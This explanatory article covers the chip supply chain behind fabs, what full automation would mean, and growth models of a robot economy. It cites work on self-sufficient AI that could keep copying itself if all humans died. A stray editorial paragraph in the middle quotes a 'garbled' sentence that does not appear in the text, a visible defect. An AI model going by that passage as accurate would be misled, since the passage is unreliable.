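# Bootstrapping robots, tools and fabs for fully automated chip manufacturing

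## The chain of factories behind a chip factory

In fully automated chip manufacturing, AI systems and robots would do all the work of making computer chips, including building the factories and the machines inside them. No such industry exists. People staff today's chip factories and the plants that supply them with equipment, parts and materials. An automated industry would have to start with goods made by human workers and then produce those goods itself, a process engineers call bootstrapping.

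Much of the interest in the subject comes from people who forecast AI progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a "chip production feedback loop" in which robots mine and transport raw materials, then build and run chip factories. The extra chips help train better AI systems, which design better robots. Forethought expects AI to take over this loop last, after software research and chip design, because the work is physical and spread across the whole supply chain. It also expects this loop to be the slowest, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

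### Inside a fab

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 300 millimeters across in modern plants. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, construction of a typical fab employs 6,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs roughly $10 billion. The finished fab has four levels. One is the cleanroom, where about 1,200 machines process the wafers in air almost free of particles, and the other three support it. The level above the cleanroom holds fans and filters. The level directly below, called the sub-fab, holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, as well as pipes that carry gases and liquids to the machines and remove waste. The lowest level holds the chillers, compressors and main electrical panels. Much of the machinery that needs maintenance is therefore outside the cleanroom.

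Factories build chips in layers. Deposition machines lay a thin film on the wafer. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it. Etching machines carve the pattern into the film, and cleaning machines remove the residue. These steps repeat for each layer, dozens of times in all. Other machines heat the wafer, implant ions to change how it conducts, or measure it to check the work. Few companies make these machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that, around 2021, two Japanese firms held 96% of the market for resist-coating machines and two American firms held 91% of the market for one common type of deposition machine.

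Leading-edge fabs run the most advanced production processes, which AI chips require. One of the newest in 2026 is N2, from Taiwan's TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, the company aims to start mass production of N2 at five facilities in the first year, while chipmakers seldom start a new process at even three. TSMC sorts its fabs into classes of about 10,000, about 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month. It rates the smallest class worst on operating cost and on the time a wafer spends in process, so an automated industry that began with one small fab would be at a disadvantage on both.

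A wafer spends months in process. museum-digital, an online museum catalogue, gives an industry average of 11 to 13 weeks, and up to 15 weeks for the 14- to 7-nanometer generations of chips. N2 is several years newer, and its wafers are unlikely to be finished faster.

Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, and it depends on a very long run of steps going right. If a chip passes through 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of leaving it intact, only about 37% of chips survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). At 99.99% per step, about 90% do. Engineers raise yield by running wafers, tracing defects to their causes, adjusting the machines and repeating. They can inspect wafers partway through and run many trials in parallel, but some defects show only in the finished chip, so finding them takes a full pass. At 12 weeks per pass, only about four consecutive passes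 fit in a year. A new fab therefore starts below its full output of working chips. An existing fab would probably also fall below full output if it changed its machines or replaced its human maintenance crew with robots.

### From the fab back to the mine

A fab cannot add capacity without chipmaking equipment. SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' industry association, put worldwide equipment sales at a record $40.53 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The companies that sell these machines mostly assemble them from other companies' parts. One EUV machine contains over 100,000 components from more than 800 suppliers, according to a Nikkei report cited in Neowin's *After chip shortage manufacturers are now facing shortage of chip making equipment* during the shortage of the early 2020s. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, listed Germany as the only country supplying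 the mirrors and laser amplifiers in EUV machines.

Chip equipment makers also ran short of precision parts in 2026. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that the delays were for critical components. A month earlier, *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traced the bottleneck to the equipment makers' suppliers of high-precision parts, who need two to three years to expand.

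Many of those parts start on a machine tool, a machine that cuts, grinds or forms metal. DIGITIMES's *AI帶動日本工具機訂單創高 資料中心、半導體零件加工需求增* (2026) reported a steep rise in orders for Japanese machine tools and attributed it to demand for data-center and chipmaking parts. Machine tools also make parts for robots and other machine tools. According to Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026), the United States imports about half the machine tools it uses and has no confirmed volume builder of precision grinders or of machines that grind small gears. Robot joints depend on finely finished gears, so a country can have robot companies but lack the machines needed to make robot joints.

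Each of these levels needs materials. Fabs consume silicon wafers, photoresists and very pure gases. Equipment makers need special glass and ceramics, machine tool builders need iron castings and hardened steel, and electric motors need magnets, often made of rare earth metals. Making each of these materials requires a refinery or chemical plant, which depends on a mine.

The chain produces robots, and in an automated industry robots would also do the physical work that people now do at each level.

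| Level | What it supplies | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs | Chips | Chipmaking equipment, wafers, chemicals, gases, power |
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that pattern, coat, etch, clean and measure wafers | Precision parts, chips |
| Precision parts | Mirrors, valves, pumps, bearings, gears | Machine tools, special materials |
| Machine tools | Machines that shape metal parts | Castings, precision parts, chips, other machine tools |
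| Materials | Silicon, photoresists, metals, magnets | Mines, refineries, chemical plants and their machinery |
| Robots | Physical work at every level | Gears, motors, magnets, batteries, chips |

Chips appear in the right-hand column three times, and each appearance closes a loop.

The shortest loop runs from chips to chipmaking equipment and back. SEMI's *Chipping in for equipment suppliers* estimated that a typical process machine contains about 100 FPGAs (chips that buyers can reconfigure with software) and accounts for at least two million chips of a fab's yearly output. The chips in all chipmaking equipment made up far less than 1% of the world market. Even so, SEMI blamed chip shortages for part of the rise in equipment delivery times, from three to six months in 2020 to an average of 14 months in July 2021. SEMI had a reason to stress the shortages, since it was asking chipmakers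 to serve its members first. But Wang (2026), in *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*, reported that makers of test machines were again short of processors and FPGAs. The loop causes trouble when other buyers get the chips first, and whoever controls chip allocation can fix that without building anything. Wafer makers are in a similar loop because, according to SEMI, they also need equipment containing chips to expand.

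A longer loop passes through machine tools. Computers control nearly all modern machine tools, and their controllers, motor drives and position sensors contain chips. The tools cut parts for the equipment that fabs use to make chips. This loop also needs few chips, but it is slow because it runs through several sets of factories, each with its own construction lag (the time between committing resources to new capacity and that capacity starting to produce).

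The robot loop could be much bigger. Every robot needs chips for its motors and sensors, plus a powerful processor, on board or in a data center, to run the AI that controls it. A fleet large enough to replace the workforce of several industries would use a significant share of chip output.

The world already has chips, machine tools and some robots, so an automated sector could get started despite these loops by buying its first stock from existing industry. The loops do affect how fast the chain can grow. To sustain a given growth rate across the whole chain, every level in a loop must grow at about that rate, or the levels that draw on it must find a way to use less of its output.

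### Four things "automated" can mean

People who discuss automated chipmaking often mean different achievements by it, and they sometimes treat evidence for an easy one as evidence for a hard one.

The easiest goal is a fab that runs without operators. Leading-edge fabs are already close to this, with overhead transport systems that carry wafers from machine to machine. They still need technicians because the machines break down and wear out.

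To take over maintenance from those technicians, robots would have to open the machines, clean them, replace seals and worn parts, and close them up without contaminating anything. They would have to do the same for the pumps in the sub-fab. These jobs vary far more than moving wafers does, and a mistake can ruin product for weeks before anyone finds the cause.

Building the fab is another kind of work for robots. Intel lists 600,000 cubic meters of concrete, 35,000 tons of structural steel and 9 million meters of cable for one construction project. Crews then have to install and connect the machines. A robot that can change a seal in a cleanroom may be useless for pulling cable through a half-finished building, and vice versa.

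The last and hardest goal is for the whole chain to reproduce without people. Robots would then also staff the equipment makers, the 800 suppliers behind an EUV machine, the machine tool builders, the chemical plants and the mines, and they would make more robots. Engineers who design self-copying factories use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and inputs that a system can make, and here closure would have to be complete. A chain with an unstaffed fab still falls short if people polish the mirrors for the fab's lithography machines.

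The strictest version of that last claim comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A stock of spare parts would let the systems survive for a while, but they also have to grow, so they need mines and machine tools. The definition is wider than an automated chip industry because it includes power plants and everything else the AIs depend on. The AIs must also already be doing the work, so a population would not be self-sufficient if people still ran power plants that AI could run.

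Cotra thinks the milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years, but regards it as a late one and has suggested weaker versions. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed how many people an AI population would still need and whether they would need any skill. Cotra imagined a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing what an AI told them, alongside millions of robots. Lee agreed that AI-directed human labour would come well before full self-sufficiency, but put the number of people in the tens of millions. He reasoned that a mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% of jobs its robots cannot do, and that there are a great many such places.

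Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answered that either companies will already have trained AI on that know-how, because automating the work is profitable, or AI will be good enough at learning to work it out by trial and error. The first answer seems to fit chipmaking's best-funded firms better than a small valve supplier, which has less incentive to automate. As for the second, the 12 weeks a wafer spends in the fab limit how quickly anyone can learn from trials there.

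### Delay and dependence

The delay the chain adds depends largely on whether its construction lags overlap. Intel's figure for a fab is three to five years, and 俊熹's figure for new capacity in precision parts is two to three. The total is five to eight years if the fab's builders wait for the new parts capacity, but the parts lag may add nothing if the parts makers expand while the fab is being built. Overlap requires suppliers to invest before orders are certain, and 俊熹 reports that parts makers outside China have been reluctant to do so because they doubt that AI demand will last. Better planning, or a buyer willing to pay in advance, could remove the delay caused by building in sequence, but it would not shorten the longest single lag.

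The other question is when growth stops depending on human-operated capacity, meaning factories, mines and suppliers that cannot run without people doing physical work. Suppose robots could double the output of every level each year except EUV mirror polishing, which human specialists expand by 20% a year. Once the spare mirrors run out, deliveries of EUV machines grow by 20% a year, and in time so does leading-edge chip capacity, unless engineers find a way to get more chips from each mirror. Robots might by then do 99% of the work in the chain, but the remaining 1% would still limit growth. If AI can train and direct new mirror polishers quickly, however, the human-operated part of the chain might expand much faster than it does now, and the industry could grow very fast for years while still depending on human labour.

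In the paragraph on unwritten knowledge, the sentence beginning "The first answer seems to me-too industries" came out garbled. It should read "The first answer fits large chipmakers better than small valve suppliers, which have less incentive to automate."

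## Growth models: how fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

If robots did every job in the chain, including mirror polishing, growth would depend on how quickly factories and machines could produce more factories and machines. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the limit. This limit, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

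### A two-sector example

In a simple model, an economy makes only machines and robots, and uses both to make each. Making 100 machines a year ties up 150 machines and 100 robots. Making 100 robots a year ties up 50 machines and 100 robots. Making 100 of each therefore takes 200 machines and 200 robots. Yearly output is half the stock, so if nothing wears out, the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. New machines and robots go straight to work, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 years.

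This economy could make more robots for a while by making fewer machines, but the extra robots would soon have no machines to use. It can't keep growing faster than 0.5 a year with any mix of the two products, and if it starts with the wrong mix, it has to correct it before it can grow that fast.

Needing fewer robots would speed up growth less than one might expect. If every job needed half as many robots, the economy would grow at 0.59 a year. If it needed no robots, it would still need 150 machines to make 100 machines a year, so it could grow at only 0.67 a year.

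### The calculation for the US economy

In the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies von Neumann's method to the US economy. Part 1 uses official input-output tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors and show what each buys from the others. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that industries hold and how fast these wear out.

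In the model, output has three uses. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out capital, or it adds new capital. As an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A, D and B are tables that give, respectively, the inputs an industry uses up, the capital it has to replace and the capital it holds, per dollar of its output. Only one growth rate g lets every essential industry produce a positive amount. This is the von Neumann growth rate, and the corresponding x is the mix of industries that can sustain it. The calculation for machines and robots above is the same, with A and D set to zero.

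Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years, if labour is free and plants run as they do now. Including the robots and computing needed to replace the workers lowers the rate to 0.56. This assumes a $30,000 robot that works nearly all the time and does the work of about four full-time employees, plus a very uncertain amount of computing per worker. If every plant also ran around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilization, the rate would be 0.79 and the economy would double in under 11 months.

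Each row of the table adds a cost to those in the rows above it. The figures are growth rates per year.

| Costs included | Plants run as now | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

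Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could service machines faster than people do but could not avoid all downtime. Consumption makes the largest difference to growth. The bottom row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which the economy grows at a rate of 0.32 a year and doubles in 2.2 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a simpler case for general readers, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

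That article also says a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect on growth. The results in Part 1 show a larger effect. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times the computing, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 with plants running as they do now, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Growth is still extremely fast by historical standards, but much slower than in the central case.

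In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction and machinery would provide about 37% of output, compared with 6% today, and machinery's share alone would be 16 times larger. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy, which would take years.

### The cost of waiting for factories

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, and this costs more when the economy is growing quickly. Part 3 of Binder's series explains why with an economy of one sector. Its capital K produces a·K of output a year and the economy reinvests all of it, but output becomes working capital only after a delay τ. The capital that starts work today therefore comes from the output of τ years ago:

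dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gτ). Substituting this and dividing both sides by K gives

g = a·exp(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the old stock, which paid for today's new capital, a smaller fraction of the current one. One can solve the equation by guessing g, calculating the right-hand side and adjusting the guess until the two agree. For a = 0.8 a year, close to Binder's around-the-clock figure, the results are:

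| Lag τ | Growth rate g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |

The full model behaves similarly. When Binder gives all buildings and equipment a half-year lag, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58.

When construction lags are long, shortening them raises the growth rate more than making capital more productive does. With a three-year lag, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the growth rate from 0.31 to 0.43. Cutting the lag to one year while keeping a at 0.8 raises it from 0.31 to 0.49.

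Chip production capacity is among the slowest to expand. Intel says a fab takes three to five years to build. Because builders commit materials gradually, Binder counts the effective lag as about half the construction time, which would be 1.5 to 2.5 years for a fab. If everything in an economy had that lag, the economy would double in 1.6 to 2.0 years.

Most of the economy is faster to build than a fab, but new fabs consist mainly of concrete, steel and machines rather than chips, so the one-sector equation doesn't fully apply to chips. Chip capacity can therefore grow as fast as everything else if construction starts early enough, though this ties up more capital in unfinished fabs. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, resources put into a fab two years before it opens could otherwise have grown 3.3-fold by then, so the fab effectively costs 3.3 times as much. This extra cost falls on a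 small part of the economy, since all electronics make up only 6.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Binder, posting as djbinder, therefore doubts that chips would be the sector that limits growth, but other forecasters disagree.

The argument holds only if someone orders the fabs in time. At a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year, an economy grows sixfold in three years, so a fab that takes three years to build must serve a market six times larger than when the project began. The planner in a model knows that this demand will come, but real suppliers don't, which is why many parts makers have hesitated to expand. Early growth also differs from steady growth because no new fab can open until the first one is finished, however much is spent.

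### How Part 3 treats chips

Part 3 replaces the uniform lags with a separate set for each sector. For advanced chips it uses a wafer cycle of 90 days, close to the industry average. It also gives chip fabs and 18 other industries a commissioning delay, the time between finishing a plant and getting useful output from it. Binder assumes that AI cuts the wafer cycle and the commissioning delay to about a third, eliminates time spent on regulation and builds everything as fast as the quickest projects on record. With these lags and plants working around the clock, the whole economy grows at 0.68 a year.

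A threefold cut would bring the wafer cycle to about 30 days. Some of that cut is plausible because wafers spend part of their time in the fab waiting for machines. But queues shrink when machines have time to spare, and in the same calculation plants run around the clock. A fab could run around the clock and still have short queues if its machines broke down less often or if it bought more of them, though the extra machines would raise the capital cost of each chip.

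A shorter wafer cycle would also speed up commissioning, because engineers could fit 12 consecutive passes into a year instead of four. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who works on yield, suggests that AI could do the engineering work in a fab 100 to 1,000 times faster. The analysis between passes would then take almost no time, but the passes would take as long as they do now. Binder partly agrees and lists the gradual rise of fab yields among the delays that AI could shorten but not eliminate. The factor of three is a judgment about how far those delays could shrink, and no fab has tested it.

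Part 3 also leaves out order backlogs, because a long queue for a product does not mean the product takes long to make. The waits of up to 40 months that Wang reported for chip equipment makers would therefore count only insofar as they reflect the time needed to make the parts. This is reasonable for an economy whose suppliers have already expanded in step with demand, but it would be misleading for the first years of a build-up, when shortages of particular parts limit who can expand. The model gives the robot and computing sectors no lag of their own, although the chips they buy are still delayed by the wafer cycle.

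### Faster production methods

Part 1 assumes that a robot economy would keep using production methods designed for human workers. Most of Part 3 estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it changed those methods, using only current or past technology. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This range combines the effects of five changes, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

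| Change | Evidence used | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drop offices, payroll services, driver cabs and other things that serve workers | Sector-by-sector review of what industries buy and own | How much legal, accounting and management work would remain |
| Run average plants more like the best ones | Productivity gaps between US plants | Whether the best plants save capital or mostly labour |
| Build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner | Estimates by the AI model Claude of how far each type of capital could shrink | No measurements support the estimates |
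| Use more robot labour and less machinery | Studies of how plants respond to wages | The studies cover small wage changes, and robot labour would cost about 8% of a human wage |
| Bring back older production methods | US input-output tables from as early as 1947 | Only 97 of the 398 sectors are comparable with older ones |

Binder is most confident about removing what serves human workers. This change alone raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with the largest saving coming from offices. Adding the next three changes raises the rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 if equipment can shrink as much as Claude estimates.

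Older methods help because manufacturers have long been replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employed fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. If robot labour is nearly free, the older mill is the better choice. When the model can choose the cheapest method from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017, and also leaves out what serves human workers, growth reaches 1.12 a year using only the goods that are easiest to compare. The highest results, 1.69 to 1.84, use all 97 comparable sectors and add the changes to plant management and equipment life.

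Chipmaking would benefit less than steelmaking from older methods and short-lived equipment. No method for making processors existed in 1947, and in Binder's calculation all robots and computing come from the 2017 economy. Short-lived equipment would also help little in a leading-edge fab, because a lithography machine that had to last only two years would still need equally precise mirrors. A range of 1 to 2 a year for the whole economy could therefore be too high for chipmaking, even if it is right for metals, buildings and ordinary machinery. Faster growth elsewhere would also raise the opportunity cost of waiting for each fab.

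### A separate estimate from robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar doubling time in 2025 using a different method. They started with robots and the factories that make them, and estimated that such a system could produce a second one of the same size in about a year, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking.

Binder values the work of a humanoid robot at about $260,000 a year, based on a wage of $30 an hour, so a $30,000 robot would earn back its price in about six weeks. But making more robots also requires factories, metalworks and power plants, which are much larger investments. Binder's tables include that supporting capital, which is why the economy takes about a year to double.

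The two estimates agree, which is some evidence that the doubling time for average industrial capital is on the order of a year. They are not fully independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and both assume full automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating all production would sharply raise growth, even if nobody automated research, but their conclusion does not establish the doubling time.

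### How well the method fits chipmaking

An input-output table records averages, so it treats a dollar spent on a simple cleaning machine the same as a dollar spent on an EUV machine, which only ASML can make. The model can show that the chipmaking equipment sector as a whole has enough steel, electronics and labour to double in a year, but not whether ASML's mirror supplier could do the same. It also treats the United States as a closed economy, so a machine imported from the Netherlands or Japan counts as if American factories could make it by their usual methods. Sun's findings about precision grinders suggest that this is false for some essential tools.

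Averaging over broader sectors does not always make growth look faster. When Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with international tables that have only 45 sectors, the US rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Results for other rich countries were broadly similar, so the doubling time of about a year does not depend on a quirk of the American accounts. But even 398 sectors are far too few to reveal a product with a single supplier.

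The capital data are even coarser, covering only about 70 broad industries. Binder gives each detailed sector the capital intensity of its broad industry, so a chip fab gets the same capital per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics. Because many of those makers mainly assemble parts, this probably understates the cost of expanding chip capacity.

Even so, chipmaking is unusually capital-heavy. According to Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a semiconductor plant has to run for 235 days before the energy that has flowed through it in materials and power equals the energy used to build it, compared with 38 days for an aluminium plant.

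Part 4 also calculates a payback time for each sector, which is how long the sector's capital takes to produce enough of its own output to replace itself, including everything needed indirectly. It is about 29 days for machine tools and 10 days for computing. Solar power takes 1.6 years, and switching the economy to it cuts the maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to 0.48. On these figures, electricity would limit growth long before machine tools or chips did. But the 29 days are for an average machine tool, and the few that can finish a robot's gears or an EUV machine's parts could take far longer to multiply. Binder concedes that robots and silicon chips, with their long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy or bulk materials.

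The age of the data matters more for chips than for most goods. Binder explains that the latest detailed tables cover 2017, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the tables then take years to assemble. Cement and steel plants have changed little since then, but leading-edge chipmaking changed a great deal when chipmakers began using EUV machines in mass production in about 2018. Binder updated the mix of data center equipment to reflect AI hardware but kept the 2017 method for making the chips.

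The most important assumption is that robots can do everything from the start. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take just over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The argument assumes that most people can learn those tasks, which may not be true of mirror polishing.

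*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a mainstream economics paper, argues instead, with preliminary numbers, that "weak links" would restrain growth as AI automates more of the economy. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum made the related complaint that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

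According to Binder's equation, if the supply of hand-polished EUV mirrors in the earlier example grew by 20% a year, leading-edge chip production would eventually grow at a rate of 0.18, compared with 0.79 in the model when everything can expand together. Industries that need those chips would slow down too. Industries that could use older chips, which fabs make without EUV machines, would not face that limit.

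## Growth models: getting from today's industry to an automated one

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, and the US economy does not. To match the fastest-growing mix in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of US output would have to rise 16-fold, primary metals such as steel and aluminium from 0.6% to 6.7%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. Even with AI that could do every job, the economy would still have to build the missing machinery plants and steel mills, using the output of the few that exist, before it could grow that fast.

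### Growing from a seed

The simplest model of the start splits the economy in two. Investors take a fraction s of the existing economy's yearly output Y and spend it on the seed capital stock, meaning the first robots, tools and plants of an automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K also grows by itself at the von Neumann rate g:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If Y stays constant and the automated sector starts with nothing, the solution is

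K(t) = (sY/g)·(exp(gt) − 1)

At first, most of the growth in K comes from what investors buy. Later the exponential term takes over, and the purchases hardly matter.

Total output has doubled once the automated sector makes as much as the old economy does. If each unit of yearly output needs κ units of capital, this happens when K = κY. Putting that into the solution, Y cancels, and the time T to the first doubling is

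T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/s)

The United States has very roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so κ is about 3. With g at 0.6 a year, if investors commit 13% of GDP, gκ/s is 13.8 and the natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.70, so T is 2.70/0.6, or 4.5 years. If they commit 0.1% of GDP, gκ/s is 1,800 and T is 12.5 years. Binder's results in Part 2 of the series are about five and twelve years, so the formula comes within about half a year of both.

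| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 9.7 years |

Because s is inside the logarithm, investing 1/130 as much delays the doubling by only eight years when g is 0.6. Lowering the growth rate has a larger effect, since halving g from 0.6 to 0.3 adds ten years when investment is 0.1% of GDP.

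Binder treats 13% as an upper limit because it is roughly what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. Most other output is consumer goods and services that an automated factory could not use. Even 13% is generous because, as Binder notes elsewhere, most investment today replaces worn-out capital. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would shrink instead of holding steady. Diverting half as much would add about a year.

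The second doubling is much quicker. For total output to reach four times its starting level, the automated sector has to produce three times as much as the old economy. With 13% of GDP invested and g at 0.6, that takes another 1.8 years.

The weakness of the seed model is that it has only one kind of capital, K. In the model, investors can spend sY on any mix of lathes, robots and chips, and the old economy will supply it. In reality, few companies make lathes, and those companies already have customers.

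### A planner with 71 sectors

Part 2 therefore follows individual industries. Binder imagines a planner who runs the whole US economy and knows what is coming. At every moment the planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build there, subject to these rules:

- A sector cannot produce more than its installed capital allows, though the planner may leave capital idle.
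- New investment can use only the output that remains after the economy has supplied its industries, replaced worn-out capital and served consumers.
- The planner cannot move capital from one sector to another.

Consumption of every good stays at today's level, so living standards do not fall. Net exports also stay fixed, so existing trade continues but all additional production has to come from American plants.

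The planner aims for the largest possible economy at the end of the period, in the mix of industries that grows fastest. If the period is long enough, a planner with some other goal would behave almost the same way, according to a result in growth theory called the turnpike theorem. The best way to produce a great deal of anything is to move to the fastest-growing mix, stay there, and switch to the desired product near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a fast road. Even a planner who wanted only chips would spend the early years on steel, construction and machinery.

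Solving this problem for all 398 sectors of Part 1 would take too long, so Binder uses official tables with 71 sectors. The coarser tables lower the steady growth rate slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53 a year if plants run as they do now and from 0.79 to 0.71 if they are staffed around the clock.

Machinery and metals double within months because they are so small at first that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need to expand. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mostly electricity, take longest because they are already a big part of the economy and each new power plant needs a lot of capital. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

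| Growth in energy output | Free labour, plants run as now | Robots and computing paid for, plants run as now | Robots and computing paid for, plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4-fold | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8-fold | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If plants run as they do now and the cost of robots and computing is included, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. At the steady growth rate, each doubling would take 1.3 years. Growth is slower at first because the mix of industries has to change, and that change is mostly complete by the end of the first doubling. The cost of robots makes little difference, since free labour would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months. Running plants around the clock would bring it forward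 by nearly two years.

With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8. If each robot does the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, 20 million could replace 80 million people. The number of robots would be growing much faster than it has in the past. Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* puts the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years. Binder's model prices robots as a blend of machinery, electronics and car parts, and does not account for possible shortages of particular components, such as reducers (the precision gearboxes in robot joints).

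Those robots start from near zero, so people would do most of the physical work in the first years. In a more recent article, Binder describes how this might unfold in a market economy. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and underused factories would step up production. Binder thinks factory employment might even rise during the boom. He also lists machine tools as scarce. An automated sector could therefore double every year and still depend heavily on human-operated factories, because they would be making most of its equipment.

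### Lags and saving

The times above assume that new capital works as soon as the planner pays for it. Binder then adds a delay to every investment. With plants staffed around the clock, a half-year lag raises the time to the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a one-year lag raises it to 5.6. The one-year lag adds more than three years because expansion happens in rounds, and the lag delays each one. New machinery equips steel mills, their steel goes into more machinery plants, and those plants equip power stations.

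Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for a robot economy, which puts the first doubling at about four years. This assumes that structures take half a year and equipment about five weeks. The best large industrial projects now take about six months from groundbreaking to operation, most factories take one to two years, and fabs take three to five years.

Saving matters too. Under the fixed-consumption rule, the share of GDP that the planner invests passes 60% by year 2 and approaches 90% by year 4. Binder concedes that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long, and so also solves the model with a cap on the share of GDP that goes into investment. These results are for plants staffed around the clock:

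| Limit on investment | 2-fold energy, no lag | 2-fold, half-year lag | 2-fold, one-year lag | 4-fold, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, consumption fixed | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

Raising the cap above about 70% gains nothing, because by then the makers of capital goods are expanding as fast as they physically can. This matters for chip supply because extra money stops helping even in a model that assumes perfect planning, suppliers who never hesitate and workers who can all be replaced.

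Binder names two simplifications, the first of which biases the model toward optimism and the second toward pessimism. The model starts with mature automation, whereas real builders would need time to learn how to run automated construction and real investors might be slow to move. It also starts from the present economy, although companies will probably have shifted some production toward robots and capital goods by the time AI can do every job. When Binder adds lags, the model is further biased toward pessimism for chips, because it begins with nothing under construction, while chipmakers always have some fabs partly built.

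### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in houses, shops, offices and hospitals that a fast-growing economy would not need in such numbers. Binder tests whether the planner could speed up growth by demolishing some of these assets. In this version of the model, the planner can tear down any sector's capital and recover a fraction of its components, so a demolished car factory yields some construction, machinery and electronics for use elsewhere.

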